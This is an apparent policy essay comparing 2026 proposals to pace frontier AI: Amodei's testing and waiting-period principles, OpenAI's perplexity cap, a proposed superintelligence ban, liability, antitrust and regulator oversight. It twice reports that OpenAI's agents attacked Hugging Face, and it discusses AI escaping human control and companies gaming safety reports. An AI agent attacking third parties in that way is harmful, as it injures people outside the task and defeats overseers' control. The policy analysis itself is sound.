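- **Testing and auditing.** Government agencies, or testers they license, examine models for biological, cyber, loss-of-control and other national security risks. The government can block a release or a training run.
- **Embedded evaluators.** Outsiders with the same access as employees work inside each company and check its safety practices, much as supervisors do in banks.
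- **A speed limit on recursive self-improvement.** A company waits 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to improve the capabilities of later ones, with narrow exceptions for safety work.
- **Pacing the frontier.** A qualified agency can stop the training or use of a model that passes a capability threshold without matching safeguards.

Amodei wants a law because he thinks one careless company can endanger the public even if most are careful. Parekh thinks the testing and pacing rules together would come close to requiring a licence to train models.

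If training took no time and each model began work on its successor the day its wait ended, a 90-day waiting period would let a company produce about four generations of models a year, and a 60-day period about six. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* says Anthropic is adopting a 14-day wait, which would allow 26. So a legal waiting period would keep the cycle from shrinking to days, but it would not limit how much better each generation was. Companies could also keep using their older models for research during the wait.

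Critics think the plan is too weak. According to Common Dreams, Andrew Yoon of CivAI, an AI safety nonprofit, said nothing in it would stop progress from speeding up dramatically. He is right about the waiting period but less clearly right about the fifth principle, because an agency could set the thresholds low enough to stop almost anything.

Thezvi supports risk assessments and outside testing but doubts that they would be effective. He says companies could game the reports if they wanted to, and that Anthropic has already written one safety framework to satisfy Californian law and keeps another for its own use. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project, a research group, go further, arguing that nobody knows how to judge reliably what a model might become capable of, so approving models one by one would let companies continue dangerous work with official approval.

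When nobody knows whether a model is safe, whether training continues depends on who has the burden of proof. Training stops if the developer must show that the model is safe, but goes ahead if the government must show that it is dangerous. The draft bill that Anthropic promoted in October put the burden on the government, which would have needed to persuade a judge that a catastrophe was imminent. The November outline would be much stronger if legislators moved that burden to developers.

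### A limit measured by perplexity

Amodei would let capabilities rise as fast as safety measures can keep up. Altman and Brockman give a different reason for limiting AI in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They argue that even a perfectly aligned system might escape human control if it were far beyond human understanding. They would therefore cap how far AI may exceed people, and raise the cap as safety techniques improve and people become more capable. To pass each threshold, a company would have to show that it had sufficient safeguards. The main test at the first threshold would be whether people can still monitor what the models are doing.

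They propose to measure capability mainly by perplexity, which NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* describes as a measure of how well a language model predicts text. The model reads a passage and, before seeing each word, gives a probability to every word that might come next. (Strictly, it predicts tokens, which are words or parts of words.) Its perplexity on a passage of *N* words is

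perplexity = exp(−(1/*N*) × Σ ln *p*ᵢ)

where *p*ᵢ is the probability it gave to the *i*-th word that actually appeared. If a model gave the four words of a sentence probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/4, their product is 1/256 and the perplexity is the fourth root of 256, which is 4. On average, the model was as unsure as someone choosing among four equally likely words. Lower scores are better. A low score is some evidence of intelligence, because predicting the next line of a proof is easier for a system that can follow the proof.

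OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has admitted that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and misses gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*. The second problem is more serious for a limit on capability, because a company could make a model much more capable without improving its perplexity. This is presumably one reason OpenAI also wants to use other evaluations. Perplexity alone also cannot show how far a model exceeds people, because the formula has no reference point for human ability.

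Altman and Brockman's complaint that they make safety decisions without knowing rivals' standards fits an assurance game. Publishing OpenAI's perplexity figures addresses that lack of knowledge, but the figures come from OpenAI's own code, so outsiders can't verify them. The proposal also sets no starting limit and names nobody to check compliance or punish a breach. Still, companies can start using a common measure before any law exists, and a regulator would need one anyway. Amodei, who wants enforcement by law, welcomed OpenAI's figures as a step towards a shared measure.

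### A ban on superintelligence

In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed to ban superintelligence permanently. Their bill would also pause advanced AI development until a new federal department had written safety rules. Individuals who broke the ban could face up to 20 years in prison. A company could face the "corporate death penalty", a court action that would permanently dissolve it, according to MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI*. Sanders's office argued that companies had promised to stop if their technology became unsafe but had done nothing meaningful to back up that promise. This criticism was too harsh, since OpenAI and Anthropic had briefly paused some training that summer.

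A ban has to define what it forbids. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a one-page summary by Sanders and Casar, covered any system that can match or exceed human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. Some models already on sale might meet that description. Their press release, reprinted in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, set a higher threshold, covering systems that exceed people across most domains. Both versions also included systems able to disempower humanity. Officials would have to judge whether a particular model met the definition, and Westover and Sheffield say nobody can make that kind of judgment reliably.

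The pause is the sponsors' best answer to this problem, because it would hold back advanced systems while officials worked out how to judge them. Casar also said the bill would immediately halt the use of AI in place of people to develop new AI, a practice Amodei would only slow.

The bill is unlikely to become law. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) gave it little chance in a Republican Congress, though some employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind endorsed it. Parekh notes that Democrats will control both houses from January 2027. Any bill will still need the president's signature or enough votes to override his veto.

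### Leaving it to customers and courts

Zuckerberg's and Huang's position requires no new law. Zuckerberg argues that nobody will buy a dangerous product, so a laboratory that neglects safety will fall behind. According to Clubic's *Les géants de l’IA veulent ralentir*, he said that declining to sell faster cars until they are safe is different from giving up on making better cars. Huang would rely first on existing rules about cybersecurity and damages.

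*Radical Optionality* accepts that AI companies have strong incentives to avoid catastrophes that would ruin their reputations, but finds serious limits to relying on the market alone. One is that customers mainly punish failures that affect them. In July, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face while running mostly on an internal research model that nobody could buy, so no customer could have avoided the harm by choosing another product.

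Support for using existing law extends beyond the AI industry. Lina Khan, a former chair of the Federal Trade Commission, argues that current laws already cover dangerous or defective AI products. Courts can protect both customers and people who never used the product, and they can judge harm that has happened instead of predicting what a model might do. But damages come too late if a disaster is irreversible. Amodei wants both regulation and liability, and says that obeying a safety law should not protect a company from being sued.

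### Regulatory capture and self-appointed guardians

David Sacks calls Amodei's plan regulatory capture because large companies can absorb the fixed cost of compliance and small ones cannot. VandeHei and Allen report that Sacks also says it would not work at all for the many small, custom models that businesses now use. The obvious reply is to exempt those models. The plan Amodei published in June required testing only for models trained with more than a set amount of computing power, according to The Context's *Dario Rewrites the AI Policy Debate Around 'the Exponential'* (2026). Lawfare notes that Amodei has repeatedly asked legislators to reduce the burden on smaller companies not at the frontier.

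An exemption answers the charge about small models, but not the charge that a start-up trying to reach the frontier would face rules its established rivals had helped write. Anthropic's lobbying makes the second charge reasonable. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, said that Anthropic had used its influence in Washington to support exactly one federal bill, the October draft, which did little of what Amodei's essay proposes. Amodei has defended the company's record by citing choices that cost it money, such as delaying Mythos and refusing to sell to Chinese companies. He also conceded, as thezvi recounts in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, that critics could suggest an ulterior motive for each.

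Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, believes Amodei is sincere but objects to letting him design his own supervision. He asks who would pay the embedded evaluators. Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. He argues that evaluators earning a fifth as much as the staff beside them would eventually apply to join the company, while those paid at staff rates would depend on the same funders. Karpf compares the arrangement to Enron's relationship with Arthur Andersen, the auditor that failed to expose Enron's fraud. Bank supervisors are different, he says, because the government requires banks to admit them and can impose heavy fines.

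When Karpf wrote in September, Amodei's main practical step was a voluntary commitment by Anthropic. In November, Amodei asked for government testers with the power to block training, which addresses much of the complaint about self-regulation. To address the remaining problem of pay, a government could charge AI companies a fee, hire the evaluators itself and bar them for some years from joining any company they had inspected.

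### If China does not follow

Amodei answers the China objection by proposing to lengthen the American lead so that companies can use some of that time for safety. He would block sales of chips and chip-making equipment to China and cut off Chinese customers' remote access to data centres, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). He would also act against distillation, in which a developer trains a model on a better model's answers.

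This makes it harder to coordinate with China, which was the third step of his September plan, because a government that expects to stay behind whatever it signs has less reason to accept limits. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit* quotes *China Daily* as calling the plan a club that had drafted its membership rules before announcing the guest list.

The United States could still begin alone. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests that domestic regulation may be a good place to start, although the group's earlier plan put international coordination first. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* presents domestic regulation as more feasible than an international agreement, but is fairly pessimistic about both. Starting at home would let American officials test inspection methods before asking China to accept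 them.

China's absence would limit how long the United States could hold back, but wouldn't necessarily prevent it from doing so. If American companies are six to twelve months ahead, they could wait 60 to 90 days and still be ahead, especially since research continues during the wait. A permanent ban would outlast any lead, which is why Sanders and Casar's bill would commit the United States to seeking international agreements and using export controls to prevent superintelligence anywhere in the world.

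### Antitrust law

Companies that agree to slow down may be breaking the law. The Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, forbids "every contract, combination ... or conspiracy, in restraint of trade" (quoted in Lawfare). Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* warns that a court could treat a pacing agreement as competitors agreeing to restrict output or slow innovation. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, had raised the same doubt in June. In September, Amodei asked for a waiver that would let laboratories discuss joint limits, according to Miller (2026) in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*.

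Lawyers disagree about whether the companies need an antitrust exemption. John Bergmayer of Public Knowledge, a consumer group, thinks the companies have hurt their case by talking about slowing down. In his view, they could have written safety protocols together and let slower releases follow. David Lawrence, a former policy director of the Justice Department's antitrust division, argues that agreements to prevent a catastrophe increase output and competition.

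Enforcers are wary of an antitrust exemption. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, said that combining one with new regulation "sure sounds like moat-digging", according to Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*. Stanley Woodward, who heads the antitrust division, thought the existing rules could accommodate safety work and offered to meet any laboratory with a concern. He alluded to a 2014 policy statement that reassured companies about sharing information on cyber threats. But that statement covered technical details such as how to recognise an attack, and doesn't settle whether rivals may agree on the pace of development or the timing of releases. The government withdrew its general guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024, as aicentral's *The “Safety” Cartel* notes, and had not replaced them by July 2026.

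Private lawsuits are a risk even if antitrust enforcers are friendly. Four subscribers to AI services have filed a proposed class action claiming that the leading laboratories had already agreed to slow down, which would make the subscriptions less valuable. Cooperation on safety can also turn into collusion. Carmakers worked together on technology to reduce emissions, then agreed not to do better than the law required, and the European Commission fined them about $1 billion.

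A law that bound every company would avoid most of these problems, because each company would be obeying the government instead of a pact with its rivals. Companies can also legally match one another's actions without an agreement. MLex (2026) gives the textbook example of two petrol stations across the street from each other, which may raise their prices together if each is only watching the other. By the same reasoning, OpenAI could pause because it saw Anthropic pause. But companies would have to disclose their pauses more promptly than they did in 2026. A company that publicly invited its rivals to pause too could still face a claim that it was proposing a cartel.

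### Who watches the regulator

An agency that can stop a training run can also misuse that power. Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of an AI video company, objects that Amodei writes pages about making AI behave and nothing about the officials who would control the off-switch, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). The government's two moves against Anthropic in 2026, first over military use and then over Fable 5 and Mythos 5, support his concern. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that the standards for voluntary federal testing were still confidential in September.

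Amodei had addressed part of this in June, when he proposed limiting the blocking power to four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could speed up the other three. He also wanted safeguards against political favouritism, and in November he asked for a defined administrative process to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions.

Each safeguard makes the regulator weaker as well as fairer. If officials must publish their evidence and defend it in court, a company can train a model while the case continues. The law could let an agency stop a training run immediately for a few weeks, then require it to justify any longer halt to a judge. That would not prevent every abuse, but officials already have broad emergency powers over AI under laws written for other purposes. A law written for AI could limit how they use those powers as well as grant new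 ones.

### Whether "we cannot stop alone" is an excuse

People are normally to blame only for what they could have prevented. If Anthropic had closed in September, its rivals would have kept training, and its staff and shareholders would have suffered losses for little gain in safety. Amodei would also have lost whatever influence he has over other companies' standards. On this view, most of the blame for the race belongs to officials who could impose a common rule and choose not to.

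A company that can't stop the whole industry is still responsible for its own actions. OpenAI could not have halted the industry in July, but it could have stopped its own agents from attacking Hugging Face. Executives also created some of the pressure they cite, by founding rival companies and signing contracts that only rapid growth can pay for.

If a pause works only when all five leading companies join, an executive who says he is powerless to stop the race is right that he can't do it alone, but he can still block an agreement to pause. He can also publish the conditions under which he would pause, and stop paying lobbyists to weaken bills, without waiting for anyone else.

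The subscribers suing the laboratories accept that AI development needs to slow down, but say that a pacing agreement "substitutes collective restraint for individual accountability". A vague agreement could do that, since every signatory could blame the others if it failed. A law that sets duties for each company would avoid this problem.

So the excuse covers failing to stop the whole industry, but not the harm done by one's own models. It also doesn't cover anyone who asks for a common rule in public and resists it in private. Amodei has promised to make passing his five principles one of his top priorities as chief executive. Bullock doubts him and proposes that someone write the strong federal bill the essay describes, so that Anthropic has to say publicly whether it supports the bill.
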